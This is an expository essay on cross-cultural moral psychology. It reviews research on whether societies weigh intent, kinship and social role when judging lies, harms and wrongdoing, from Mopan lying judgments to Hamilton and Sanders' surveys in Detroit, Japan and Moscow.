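Mopan Maya speakers in Central America seem to disregard what a speaker believed when they judge whether a statement is a lie. In *On trying and lying*, Danziger (2010) used a story in which someone says something false by accident. Mopan participants called the statement a lie, but American participants did not. Mopan speakers also consider such a statement blameworthy, so the two groups differ in more than how they use the word "lie".

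The pattern seems uncommon. In *Lying*, a dissertation that compares the concept in eleven languages, Erut (2021) found that in a wide range of communities, intentions were important in judging whether someone was lying. But the question is hard to ask in some languages, such as Japanese and Korean, which have no simple way of distinguishing lying from unknowingly saying something false.

Erut also worked with Shuar and Achuar communities in Ecuador. People there may call a prediction a lie if it turns out to be false, even when nobody could have foreseen what went wrong. They do not call a promise a lie when unforeseen events prevent someone from keeping it. One explanation is that anyone who predicts the future claims to know it, and is at fault for claiming too much. Mopan speakers might similarly expect people to make sure something is true before they say it. Either way, a strict rule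 about false statements is not evidence that people would ignore intent if somebody broke a bucket.

### Answering for accidents

Strict liability means holding someone answerable for a harm whatever they intended or knew. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographies of 146 societies for it, and two raters independently coded each society. Only 38 societies had enough information about it. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of them (42 per cent), intermediate or unclear in 10, and absent in 12. The team also found collective guilt, in which a whole group answers for what one member did, in 45 of the 71 societies with enough information about that.

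The 16 societies with strict liability differed considerably. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, even an accidental killing obliged the victim's clan to kill the person responsible or another male of his clan, including newborn boys. The Suku of the Congo demanded two slaves in compensation for any killing and allowed no argument about premeditation. The Northern Paiute of the United States also demanded payment for accidental killings, but the victim's side was more likely to accept it for an accident than for a murder. Intent therefore mattered to them, although they count as one of the 16.

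Factual beliefs explain some of the other cases. Some communities among the Igbo of Nigeria, whom the raters classed as intermediate, imposed the same penalty for accidental killing as for murder. They believed that a man who killed by accident must already have committed some abomination against the earth deity, so they took the accident as evidence of guilt.

Three-quarters of the strict liability cases concerned deaths, so the survey is weak evidence about how people judge lesser wrongs. To study these, Curtin and colleagues returned to the vignette data from ten societies and compared the responses with each society's kinship intensity, the extent to which dense and binding ties of family and descent organise its life. They scored kinship intensity from nine practices, including cousin marriage, polygamy, clans and extended-family households.

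Intent mattered less in societies with higher kinship intensity. In the story of the blow, people in these societies judged the low-intent version more harshly, by 0.33 standard deviations for each standard deviation of kinship intensity, but their judgments of the deliberate blow hardly differed (0.04). The effect of intent fell most for theft (0.53), less for the blow (0.30) and poisoning (0.22), and not significantly for the forbidden food.

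This result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only ten societies and the statistical model understates the margin of error by assuming that nothing except kinship makes the weight of intent differ between them. The Sursurunga had one of the two highest scores for kinship intensity but still judged deliberate wrongs 0.85 standard deviations more harshly than accidental ones, while the gap in Yasawa was only 0.08. Curtin and colleagues also registered their hypothesis after some preliminary analysis of the data. In the ethnographic survey, an increase of one standard deviation in kinship intensity raised the odds of strict liability by 40 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of about a third to more than a tripling.

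### Why kinship might matter

Curtin and colleagues suggest that rules that count only the outcome take hold because they keep the peace. Suppose a man from clan A kills a man from clan B. The clans agree about what happened, but A is sure it was an accident and B is sure it was murder. Everyone belongs to one of the two clans, so nobody can judge impartially. If both clans accept that only the outcome counts, they can agree on a payment without settling what the killer was thinking.

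They offer two other explanations. In a dense network, a man's relatives and obligations may predict his behaviour so well that working out his intentions is seldom worth the effort. Strong kinship may also sharpen the line between insiders and outsiders, so that people consider intentions less when judging outsiders. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the stories did not vary how the characters were related to each other or to the participants.

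The story of the two clans is the most plausible of the three, partly because ethnographers had already suggested that strict liability helps heal resentment in communities whose members can't easily leave. But it explains only why people would ignore intent in public settlements. A woman in clan A has no reason to ignore her own son's intent when he breaks a bucket.

### Barrett and Saxe's reply

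Barrett and Saxe say there is no good evidence that any society disregards motives in general, although Barrett also co-wrote the kinship study. They accept that such a society could exist, because evolutionary models show that people can sustain cooperation by responding only to others' visible actions and their results. They reject the idea that each society has a general level of interest in minds that affects how much weight it gives intent in all its moral judgments.

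Most of the societies in the ethnographic survey that supposedly care least about intent do distinguish accidents from deliberate harms in their rules about compensation. The Gikuyu of Kenya treated murder and manslaughter alike, yet they judged people by inner qualities such as honesty, generosity and courage. In the cases of the broken bucket in Madagascar and the suspicious litigants of Ku Waru, people also consider others' states of mind in one setting but seem not to in another.

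The ten-society study supports their view, because the weight given to intent varied about as much between wrongs as between societies. They also cite a figure twice as large, but it concerns verdicts rather than the weight given to intent.

They then argue that Westerners ignore intent too. In American law, someone who owns a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes and cannot plead ignorance. Americans without legal training also ignored intent when judging violations of laws with an arbitrary threshold, such as speed limits and the age of consent. They considered intent when the law had no such threshold, as with reckless driving.

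Barrett and Saxe propose that people everywhere give intent less weight in the same kinds of situation, depending on who acted, what they did and why they are being judged. Innocent intentions reduce blame less for groups than for individuals. For example, when a lorry driver hits a cyclist, American students assign more liability if he was driving for a business. The sociologist Donald Black regards this as an old pattern, with the company now in place of the family.

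Dangerous activities have a similar effect. In another experiment, a lorry driver hit a nail he could not have foreseen and injured a cyclist. Participants held him more liable if the lorry was carrying dangerous chemicals.

Whether people consider intent also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts try to restore good relations after accidents and first offences, and order compensation without considering intent. They hand serious and repeat offenders over to the state's courts, which require evidence of intent.

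### Is Western law similar?

American courts similarly separate compensation from punishment. A person who causes an accident may owe compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, even without malice or negligence. Punitive damages, which express outrage, require something worse than negligence, such as reckless indifference. Kupfer and colleagues explain that in English law, people who break a contract are generally liable whatever they intended, and courts may judge a learner driver by the standards of a qualified one. An anthropologist who studied only these English cases might wrongly conclude that the English generally disregard people's intentions.

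The comparison works well for the Suku, whose two slaves were compensation for a loss, but badly for the Nivkh, who could kill a man in revenge for an accident, which compensates nobody. Western legal systems mostly reserve strict liability for civil claims and minor offences, and are more likely to require proof of a guilty mind when the accused faces a long prison sentence. There are exceptions, such as the American felony-murder rule, under which someone can be guilty of murder for an unintended death during another serious crime. The point about groups explains more of the Nivkh case, since the avengers could kill any male of the clan. But when a company's driver accidentally kills someone in London, the company pays compensation and the driver's relatives are not killed in revenge.

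Cultures therefore still differ substantially. English and American courts pay particular attention to intent in homicide cases, where many of the 16 societies paid the least attention to it.

Barrett and Saxe allow that some situations may arise more often in one society than in another, and that people may disagree about what is dangerous or who is important. This makes the two views hard to tell apart. If strong kinship turns more quarrels into disputes between groups, people in such societies will ignore intent more often, even if every society follows the same rule about groups. Curtin and colleagues would then be right about kinship, and Barrett and Saxe would be right that no society is generally indifferent to motives.

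### Looking for a motive and giving it weight

Kupfer and colleagues distinguish two ways of disregarding a motive. People might not look for information about what a wrongdoer was thinking, or they might have it and give it little weight. In their view, people look for this information when the likely benefits exceed the effort and social risk, and then weigh it according to the situation. For example, they expect people to give a lack of intent more weight when the wrongdoer is a relative than when the wrongdoer is a stranger, though this prediction still needs a direct test.

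There is better evidence that people can know about someone's intentions or excuses and still give them less weight. People who have to do a second mental task while they judge a story can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than people who can concentrate. Strong partisans in the United States who learned that a wrongdoer had a good excuse reduced their blame less if he belonged to the other side. Societies with strong kinship ties can also look for motives. Before the Turkana of East Africa punish a man for deserting a cattle raid, they discuss whether he did it out of cowardice.

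Most vignette studies measure only how much weight people give to motives they are told about, because the experimenter tells participants what the person who caused the harm intended. Someone who never asks about motives, but takes them into account when told, will give the same ratings as someone who always asks. To distinguish these people, researchers could first record which facts participants ask for when they hear a bare report of a harm, then reveal all the facts and measure how much each one changes their judgment.

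To tell whether societies differ in the weight they give to intent across all situations or only in some, a study must also vary the situation. In the hypothetical results below, each number is that weight.

| What people are deciding | Society A | Society B, if it gives intent half the weight everywhere | Society B, if it differs only in disputes between clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to blame a neighbour | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
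| What a neighbour should pay | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| What another clan should pay | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Questions only about payments between clans could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because intent would matter less in B under either one. Much of the ethnography of strict liability has this limitation, since it concerns how families settle a death. The ten-society study included more kinds of wrong, but it had no question about what the man should pay and did not vary whether he and his victim belonged to the same group. Testing the kinship explanation would also require many more societies, or regions of one country, such as Italy, where family ties differ but the law is the same.

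## Does it matter whether the people involved are kin, friends or strangers?

The ten-society study did not vary how the people in a story were related. Other researchers have, and they have investigated three separate claims. Suppose the trader with the broken pots has a brother at the market. The first claim is that kinship creates a duty, so he must help her pick up the pieces even though a passer-by could walk on. The second is that kinship makes a harm less wrong, so if he broke the pots himself, people would blame him less than they would blame a stranger. The third is that kinship outweighs a rule of justice, so if she stole from the next stall to make up her losses, he would be right to lie to the market warden for her.

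A society could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Much of the evidence goes against the idea that kinship matters more in all three ways in countries such as India, China and Japan. One might expect it to because psychologists often call these countries collectivist, meaning that people there put the group before the individual.

### Who has to help?

*Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States* (Miller, Bersoff and Harwood, 1990) examined whether Indians and Americans see failing to help someone in need as a moral matter or as a personal decision. The researchers told 400 adults and children about someone who failed to help a person whose need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. For a third of the participants, the one who failed to help was the needy person's parent, for a third a best friend, and for the rest a stranger.

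Indians tended to see it as a moral matter in all nine combinations. Americans did so in only four:

| Need | Parent | Best friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | Moral matter | Moral matter | Moral matter |
| Moderately serious | Moral matter | Personal decision | Personal decision |
| Minor | Personal decision | Personal decision | Personal decision |

Americans and Indians both thought parents must help a child in serious need. But the relationship changed the Americans' answer when the need was moderate, and it never changed the Indians' answer. On this measure, kinship mattered more in the United States than in India. But the measure is coarse, so Indians may put both failures in the moral category and still think a father who ignores his son's headache is far worse than a stranger who does.

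Children's answers suggest how the difference arises. In *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,140 children and adults in two studies, the second of which covered five countries. The children, aged about five to ten, heard about a child who had fallen over or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by, and said whether the bystander had to help.

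*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) compares the children's answers by country. In every country, younger children generally thought that everyone had to help. Older children in the United States and Germany thought that only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan mostly still included friends and strangers, and in Uganda older children included them even more often than younger ones did. Children in the two Western countries therefore seem to learn that friends and strangers are exempt, while children in the other three seem to learn this later and less thoroughly, or not at all.

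Marshall, Gollwitzer and their co-authors acknowledge that participants may have thought of the stranger as one of their own group, since all the characters in a story had the same ethnicity and presumably lived in the same community. A Ugandan child who says that a stranger must help could be picturing someone from the next street. The researchers suspect that collectivism explains the differences between countries, but they could not test this because their samples also differed in wealth and in other ways.

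A duty to help relatives also affects how much praise or blame people get. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) reasoned that people should think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a relative, because the relative had a claim to the help. American adults do tend to judge this way, but they also blame a person who helps a stranger instead of a relative. An experimenter who measured only praise might wrongly conclude that Americans care more about strangers than about their families.

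### Does the helper have to like them?

A duty to a brother might come from the fact that he is a brother, or from the affection brothers usually feel. In her research plan, summarized on the grant database Grantome, Miller predicted that Americans would see commitments to other people as dependent on affection, undemanding and possible to give up. She predicted that Indians would see them as part of a role, potentially demanding and hard to escape.

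In 1998 Miller and Bersoff published a test of part of this prediction. They asked Indians and Americans how responsible someone was for helping a person in need, and varied both the relationship between the two and how much the helper liked the person. Liking affected the Americans' judgments except when the helper was the person's parent, and it did not affect the Indians' judgments in any of the cases.

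The clearest disagreement about relevance in the research on kinship is over whether affection affects the duty to help a relative. An Indian and an American could agree that a man ought to help his cousin move house, but disagree once they learned that he can't stand her. The American might then excuse him, while the Indian would think his feelings were irrelevant. In Dancy's terms, the American treats affection as strengthening the duty, or even as a condition of having it, while the Indian treats it as neither.

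Americans make an exception for parents. They do not think a father may neglect his daughter because he finds her dull. So they accept that some duties come with a role, whatever the person in it feels, but they disagree with Indians about which relationships carry such duties.

Some of the gap could still come from facts that participants assumed because the story left them out. Americans who hear that two relatives dislike each other may assume that they have drifted apart and that somebody else will help. Indians may assume that the two will keep meeting at family weddings and funerals. To separate these assumptions from a difference in which facts people consider relevant, researchers would have to specify in the story who else could help and how often the two relatives see each other.

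### Is it worse to wrong a relative?

A mother who could easily feed her hungry child and doesn't is much to blame, but a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a hungry person who can't pay usually isn't. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) use these cases to introduce their theory that people expect each kind of relationship to serve certain purposes, and that an act is wrong in a relationship to the extent that it damages those purposes.

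They first asked 423 Americans how much each of 20 relationships should provide care, reciprocity (fair exchange between equals), hierarchy and mating. A score near 100 meant a strong expectation, and a negative score meant the relationship should not serve that purpose. Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity but only 25 for care. Romantic partners scored above 80 for care, reciprocity and mating.

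Next, fifteen trained judges rated 86 acts for how much each would damage each purpose, setting aside whether it was right or wrong. Earp and colleagues picked twelve of these acts, three for each purpose, and used them in a second study, in which 1,320 Americans made moral judgments. The expectations from the first study predicted very accurately how wrong people would find an act in a given relationship, and did so better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or how much the two people depended on each other.

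People may judge a relative less harshly than a non-relative for one kind of wrong and more harshly for another. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment*, where 236 Chinese students rated wrongs from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong). Unfair acts, such as eating more than an equal share of food bought together, averaged 4.76 when a parent did them and 5.29 when a salesperson did. Disloyal acts, such as failing to stand up for someone under attack, averaged 5.36 for a parent and 4.83 for a salesperson. Averaging the two kinds of act would give the parent and the salesperson the same score and hide the effect of the relationship.

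Everyone in the two studies lived in the United States, so the studies cannot show whether the theory holds elsewhere. But the theory suggests another way cultures could differ. Two societies might agree that people should act in ways that serve the purpose of their relationship, yet judge the same act differently because they expect different things of a cousin or a neighbour.

In one study, Ding and colleagues asked 454 Chinese adults to imagine doing 80 per cent of a job and receiving half the pay, because a parent, superior, colleague or salesperson had divided the money that way. Over eight such stories, participants judged parents most mildly (4.86 out of 7) and salespeople most harshly (5.50). The researchers then asked 301 people in China and 273 in the United States to judge the students' 24 wrongs. The relationship affected Chinese judgments more than American ones. Chinese participants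 were stricter than Americans about superiors, colleagues and salespeople, and more lenient about parents.

The direction of this result is plausible, since the Chinese participants in the job study were also mildest towards parents, but its size is uncertain. The Chinese participants were 28 on average and the Americans 44, so the two groups were probably thinking of parents at different stages of life. The "wrongness" scale ran from 1 (extremely bad) to 100 (extremely good), which invites mistakes. Ding and colleagues say that different people judged different relationships, but also that participants rated every wrong in all four relationships. The degrees of freedom in their statistics fit the second description. They also give the same confidence interval, −0.34 to −0.13, for the gap between parents and salespeople on this 100-point scale and for the gap between parents and superiors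 on the students' seven-point scale, so at least one of these is probably an error.

Parents are also a special kind of kin, because they have authority over their children. Chinese leniency towards parents could come from respect for elders, in which case it might not extend to a younger brother who kept half the money.

McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Does it matter who harmed whom*, varied the victim's relationship to the participant as well as the wrongdoer's, making each either a family member or a stranger. The 6,354 participants lived in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each imagined seeing four incidents of either physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man who insulted her, or emotional harm, such as a woman mocking a man whose girlfriend had left him. Participants rated the wrongness of each act from 1 to 100, and the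 table gives the increase over the rating for a stranger who hurts a stranger.

| Who hurts whom | Physical harm | Emotional harm |
|---|---|---|
| Relative hurts relative | +2.25 | +1.88 |
| Relative hurts stranger | +2.33 | +5.33 |
| Stranger hurts relative | +6.15 | +4.81 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that people judge outsiders more harshly than insiders, but their estimates support this only when the victim is a relative. When the victim was a stranger, people judged their relative more harshly than they judged another stranger, perhaps because they felt ashamed or responsible. These estimates are for participants who felt equally close to both people, which must be unusual when one is family and the other is not.

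They also report that collectivism made no difference, but they did not really test whether it changes the weight of kinship. Their final statistical model allows participants in some countries to be harsher overall than those in others, and Brazilians were about 16 points harsher than Chinese participants. But the model has no term for the interaction between country and relationship, so it assumes kinship has the same weight in all six countries.

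In both of these studies, participants judged their own parents or relatives, which is different from judging how other people treat theirs. Someone may forgive her own mother for taking half the money and still think that mothers should not cheat their daughters. Her leniency would then reflect her loyalties, and she might admit that it has no bearing on how wrong the act was.

### A friend or the rule?

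In a study published in 1992, Miller and Bersoff gave Indians and Americans dilemmas in which a duty to another person conflicted with a rule of justice. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* recounts one of them, in which a man carrying a ring to his friend's wedding loses his train ticket. He has tried everything else, and must either steal a ticket from a rich man or miss the train and fail to deliver the ring. Most Indians put the duty to the other person first, while most Americans put justice first.

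This disagreement need not be about relevance. An American who would let the wedding go ahead without the ring may think that the friendship matters, but not enough to justify theft. Or he may think that friendship doesn't count at all when helping the friend requires stealing. Researchers could distinguish these views by varying what the friend stands to lose in Miller and Bersoff's dilemma, for example by replacing the ring with medicine. Someone who changed his answer would be weighing the friend's needs against the rule against stealing.

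In *Children's Reasoning about Interpersonal and Moral Conflicts*, Smetana, Killen and Turiel (1991) told stories in which friendship conflicted with justice, and varied the strength of both concerns. The 48 children were in three groups, with average ages of about 8, 11 and 14. They generally put justice and rights first, mostly out of concern for people's welfare or rights.

Kohlberg's theory of moral development ranks one of these answers as more mature. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, people at its intermediate stages fulfil the obligations to others that their community sets, and people at its highest stage follow universal principles. Someone who stole the ticket because he owed it to his friend could therefore score lower than someone who refused on principle, even if both had thought equally hard. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that the theory measured only an ethics of justice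 and undervalued reasoning about relationships, which she thought was more typical of women. If she was right, people within one country may also disagree about how much a relationship should count.

The Indian preference for the friend may not be typical of collectivist societies, since a comparison between Japan and the United States found the opposite pattern. In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024) asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people to name someone they knew, either close or distant, and to imagine seeing that person commit a crime and then being questioned by a police officer. Participants rated how likely they were to report the crime on a six-point scale, which the researchers reversed so that a higher score meant more protection.

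| | Distant person | Close person | Weight of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 3.45 | 4.51 | 1.06 |
| Japanese | 3.15 | 3.56 | 0.41 |

Closeness mattered in both countries, but more than twice as much in the United States as in Japan. The two groups also disagreed about what loyalty required. Americans tended to think it loyal to keep quiet, especially when the offender was someone close. Whoever the offender was, Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to think it loyal to tell the officer. Asking people only whether loyalty is important could have missed this difference.

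Baldwin and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words what they would do if someone close to them committed a crime. Americans more often offered support, such as warning the offender about the police. Japanese participants more often tried to persuade the offender to put things right, for instance by turning themselves in. Japanese participants also gave more reasons about society, while Americans gave more about themselves or the offender. In a further study, the cultural difference disappeared when participants were themselves the victims, so that society had less at stake.

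The evidence has a gap, because participants predicted what they would do and did not judge what would be right. A person can lie to the police for her brother and still think it wrong. Japanese participants found the decision about a close person harder than Americans did and were less satisfied with it afterwards, which suggests that they were torn.

India and Japan may differ, or the two conflicts may be too dissimilar to compare. In the railway dilemma, the friend has done nothing wrong and the theft costs a rich man the price of a ticket. In the crime study, the friend is the wrongdoer, and protecting him leaves the harm to others unaddressed. People could steal the ticket and report the crime without contradicting themselves if they thought a friend loses his claim on them by doing wrong. Neither study supports the conclusion that "collectivists" put personal ties above or below justice.

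### Are there duties to everyone?

All these experiments assume that people have some view about what they owe strangers. In a 1955 article on the Gahuku-Gama of Papua New Guinea's Eastern Highlands, the anthropologist Kenneth Read questioned whether that is true everywhere. According to Busse, in *Morality and the concept of the market seller among Gahuku-Gama*, Read argued that they judged what someone ought to do by the social context and the particular ties involved, above all kinship, rather than from a fixed standpoint of universal obligation. Read concluded that they thought of people as "social individuals", inseparable from their positions and relationships.

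This would be a deeper disagreement than any between Indians and Americans. For someone who believes that everyone deserves help, kinship adds to a duty that already exists. On Read's account, the Gahuku-Gama treat a social tie as what Dancy calls an enabler, a condition that must hold before there is any duty. Relationships matter in both outlooks, but Miller's Indian participants thought there was a duty to help strangers even when the need was minor, while the Gahuku-Gama, as Read described them, would first have had to know who the stranger was.

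Read described life in the early 1950s, and the Highlands have changed enormously since. Busse returned to Read's question in the fresh food market in the town of Goroka, where Gahuku-Gama and their neighbours trade with both people they know and people they have never met. He examined how they judge work, gifts and sales, and what they think they owe to kin and to others. Read's account needs updating if people now recognise obligations to buyers they had no previous tie to.

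Trade does not simply replace a morality of kinship with an impersonal one. In *Marketplaces and Morality in Papua New Guinea*, Busse and Sharp (2019) argue that more happens in the country's marketplaces than the buying and selling of commodities. They also question common assumptions about the kind of people that markets create, and call for closer study of what traders actually do.

Read's general claim also fails to separate the duty to give from the duty to deal honestly. People may think they owe food only to their kin and still think it wrong to cheat anyone. A seller in Goroka who gives a stranger bad sweet potatoes from the bottom of the heap would be a useful test case. If her neighbours say she has done nothing wrong, but would blame her for doing the same to a cousin, then even the duty to deal honestly depends on kinship. If they would blame her equally in both cases, their duty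 to deal honestly does not depend on kinship, even though their duty to give does.

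## Does a person's role change what they answer for?

Suppose the man who knocked over the trader's stall was the market warden, whose job includes keeping the stalls safe. People might hold him to a higher standard of care than a customer, and so blame him more for the same stumble. Now suppose he was a porter whose foreman had told him to push a loaded cart through a gap that was too narrow. People might shift some of the blame from the porter to the foreman who gave the order.

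In *The Judicial Process among the Barotse of Northern Rhodesia* (1955), the anthropologist Max Gluckman described courts in what is now western Zambia that openly used the first kind of reasoning. The judges asked how a reasonable holder of the person's position, such as a reasonable husband or headman, would have behaved, so they had to know who someone was before they could decide whether he had done wrong. As with family ties, two societies may both consider a person's position and still disagree about what it requires, for example whether a headman must feed his poorer neighbours.

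### Four everyday wrongs

The sociologist V. Lee Hamilton and the law professor Joseph Sanders spent almost twenty years studying how people in different countries judge wrongdoers in different roles. Working with Japanese researchers, they surveyed random samples in Detroit in 1977 (678 people), Yokohama in 1978 (600) and Kanazawa in 1979 (640). They reported the results in several papers and a book, *Everyday Justice* (1992). The participants judged four stories, which differed in how close the two people involved were and whether one had authority over the other. The table shows how many participants thought something should happen to the wrongdoer.

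| Story | Relationship | Detroit | Kanazawa | Yokohama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy hurts his twin in a fight over turns at baseball | Close, equal | 85% | 70% | 63% |
| A mother hurts her crying four-year-old | Close, unequal | 26% | 56% | 51% |
| A salesman sells a defective used car | Distant, equal | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| A foreman keeps up the pace of production and a worker gets hurt | Distant, unequal | 69% | 89% | 91% |

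Within each story, the researchers also varied the wrongdoer's mental state, how serious the outcome was, whether he or she had behaved this way before, and whether somebody else had influenced the act.

*Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983), the team's first comparison of the two countries, found that most of the Detroit results recurred in Japan. But the Japanese gave more weight to the wrongdoer's role and the social context, and the Americans to the deed itself. *Punishment and the Individual in the United States and Japan* (Hamilton, Sanders and colleagues, 1988) found the same contrast when people chose punishments. The wrongdoer's mental state and the seriousness of the outcome affected choices more in Detroit, and other people's influence did so more in Kanazawa. The city people lived in explained more of the variation in answers than all these facts combined.

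The evidence about role is weaker than the evidence about the other facts, because each role appeared in a different story. A mother and a twin brother differ in authority, but in these stories they also did different things to different victims. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that punishments are difficult to compare across relationships, since some, such as spanking a child or firing an employee, fit only one kind of relationship.

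In a fifth story, a robber shoots a shopkeeper, and the two are strangers. Participants in Detroit and Yokohama chose the robber's sentence, and Sanders and Hamilton later repeated the story in Moscow. The table shows how much each fact added to the average sentence. The units are roughly years, but the researchers counted a life sentence as 55 and the death penalty as 56, so a few very severe answers can raise an average a lot.

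| Change in the story | Detroit | Yokohama | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| He shot on purpose rather than by accident | 6.3 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| The shopkeeper died rather than being injured | 10.9 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| He had a prior record | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Respondents in Yokohama gave more weight to the outcome than those in Detroit, which was the only significant difference between the two cities. The American emphasis on the deed therefore does not extend to crimes between strangers. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the Japanese judged this story in a more "American" way than the Americans did.

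### Apology or dismissal

Among participants who wanted something to happen to the foreman, 55 per cent of those in Kanazawa suggested that he make amends, usually by apologising or paying the worker's medical expenses. The researchers recorded no such answers in Detroit, where just over half wanted the company to demote or fire him. For the boy who hurt his twin, 51 per cent in Kanazawa wanted amends, essentially an apology, while 59 per cent in Detroit wanted him to lose a privilege.

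These choices also affect answers to the earlier question of whether anything should happen at all. In Kanazawa, 45 per cent of those who wanted something done about the mother thought she should make amends, for example by apologising to her child. Sanders and Hamilton later suggested that Americans did not think of this option, so those who found a reprimand too harsh could only say that nothing should happen. If so, the difference between 26 and 56 per cent does not show that the Japanese respondents thought worse of the mother.

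Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers asked and coded the questions. For the boy and the mother, the Detroit interviewers asked what the "punishment" should be. The Japanese researchers thought their word for punishment was too legalistic for a family, so in Kanazawa they asked what should happen. People in Detroit also chose the salesman's punishment from a list, while those in Kanazawa answered in their own words. The overall difference nearly disappeared when people in Yokohama used a list based on the Detroit one. In Yokohama, 49 per cent chose demotion or dismissal, compared with 52 per cent in Detroit, although 13 per cent chose dismissal, compared with 33 per cent in Detroit.

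Hamilton and colleagues reply that the list was a poor measure. Their Japanese partners had warned that people would not think of these options unprompted, and that Japanese respondents seldom challenge the categories in a survey. The foreman's story avoids the problem because people in both countries answered the same open question. The American coders had no category for amends in that story, but the Detroit figure would have been only 16 per cent even if every unclassified answer there had been an apology.

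### Two ideas of the person

Hamilton and colleagues explain these results by how people in each country think of a person. They compare society to a network and argue that Americans see the individual as a separate point in it, so wrongdoing comes from inside the offender and isolating him is a sensible response. They argue that the Japanese see the individual as part of the connections, so a wrong damages a relationship that the offender should repair. This does not make the Japanese more lenient, since a public apology may be harder on someone than a fine.

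People's reasons for sending criminals to prison mostly fit this account. Detroiters were more inclined than people in Yokohama to think that making criminals suffer and keeping them away from society were good reasons. People in Yokohama preferred reforming criminals and teaching them a lesson. But they were also slightly more in favour of prison as justice for the victim. Hamilton and colleagues had expected that reason to appeal more to Americans, and suspect that the wording was ambiguous.

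To test whether people think a wrong in one part of life matters in another, researchers asked whether a university employee who hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing with his car should offer to resign. Only 4 per cent of people in Detroit thought he should, compared with 34 per cent in Yokohama, so people disagreed about whether the accident was relevant to his job. But two-thirds of people in Yokohama agreed with the majority in Detroit, and those over fifty were more likely to favour resignation. It made no difference whether the driver was a professor or a clerk, though more people would probably have wanted the professor to resign if they had been holding the driver to the standard of his position.

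Sanders and Hamilton's *Legal Cultures and Punishment Repertoires in Japan, Russia, and the United States* reports a 1990 survey of 494 people in and around Moscow, which tested whether a collectivist economy also produces the Japanese pattern. It did not. Only 7 per cent of the Muscovites who wanted something to happen to the foreman suggested amends, although this time the coding included a category for it, and nobody suggested that the mother apologise. About a third wanted the foreman to face a fine, a trial or a disciplinary hearing at work. Some of this may reflect circumstances rather than an idea of the person, because the Soviet state paid medical expenses, so the worker had less need of the foreman's money.

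*Two Faces of Justice* (1994), a review essay on *Everyday Justice*, praises the research as a milestone but cautions against assuming that people's attitudes match how a legal system works. Japanese prosecutors can suspend a case instead of taking it to court, and admirers see this as a way of bringing offenders back into the community. But the practice began as a way to reduce the workload of an overstretched system, and officials only later justified it as good for offenders. An idea of the person may therefore be a later explanation for a practice that began for other reasons.

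The reviewers also consider variation within Japan. The researchers had expected Kanazawa, an old feudal capital, to be more traditional than Yokohama. People in Yokohama generally held wrongdoers more responsible, but residents of neither city consistently gave more weight to role and context. This similarity supports a national pattern, but it comes from only two cities. A Japanese prosecutor had complained that sentences for homicide and fatal robbery varied by region, but the government study he relied on had not checked whether differences between the cases explained the variation.

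### Following orders at work

In 1993 Hamilton and Sanders asked 602 people in Washington, 600 in Tokyo and 597 in Moscow about wrongdoing in companies (*Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, 1995). This time they varied the wrongdoer's rank within each story. In one story, a fertiliser factory is over budget, and Nick is responsible for waste going into the river, which makes people downstream ill. Depending on the version, Nick is a foreman or the factory's manager, and he decides alone, goes along with a group, or acts on instructions from above. Other stories concern a faulty car, a drug that causes blindness, and a newspaper that suppresses a report about pollution.

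The law treats obedience and conformity differently. Under military law, an order can sometimes fully justify an otherwise punishable act, whereas doing what everyone else did is at best a weak excuse. Hamilton and Sanders expected ordinary people to make a similar distinction, and their participants did. Participants rated the wrongdoer's responsibility from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points lower this rating was than the rating for someone of the same rank who decided alone, averaged over the factory, car and drug stories.

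| | Subordinate, conformed | Subordinate, obeyed | Manager or team head, conformed | Manager or team head, obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12.9 | 23.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Moscow | 14.2 | 27.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Tokyo | 14.9 | 32.1 | 9.4 | 13.2 |

In all three cities, an order excused a subordinate far more than it excused a superior. In Dancy's terms, high rank is an attenuator, because it weakens the excuse that an order provides. Professional status may also weaken it. In the newspaper case, people in Washington gave a reporter who suppressed a story almost the same rating whether he had decided alone (54.5) or obeyed his superior (54.7), perhaps because they expect reporters to think for themselves.

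There is also weak evidence that orders excuse subordinates more in Tokyo than in Washington, as Hamilton and Sanders had predicted for a less individualistic society. The averages fit that prediction, but the effect of conforming or obeying did not differ significantly between countries in any of the stories, although it came close to significance in three. The effect of rank differed significantly only in the factory story. Hamilton and Sanders were struck by how similar the three cities were.

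The comparison between ranks also has a flaw. The foreman's boss tells him to dump chemicals in the river, while the manager's boss tells him only to save money. The manager therefore has more choice, and people may blame him for what he chose rather than for his rank. Hamilton and Sanders kept this difference because instructions in real companies are more general at higher ranks.

When an order reduces a subordinate's responsibility, some of it passes to other people. Hamilton and Sanders report in *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes* that participants who held one employee less responsible tended to hold others more responsible. But participants who held the employees more responsible also held the company more responsible.

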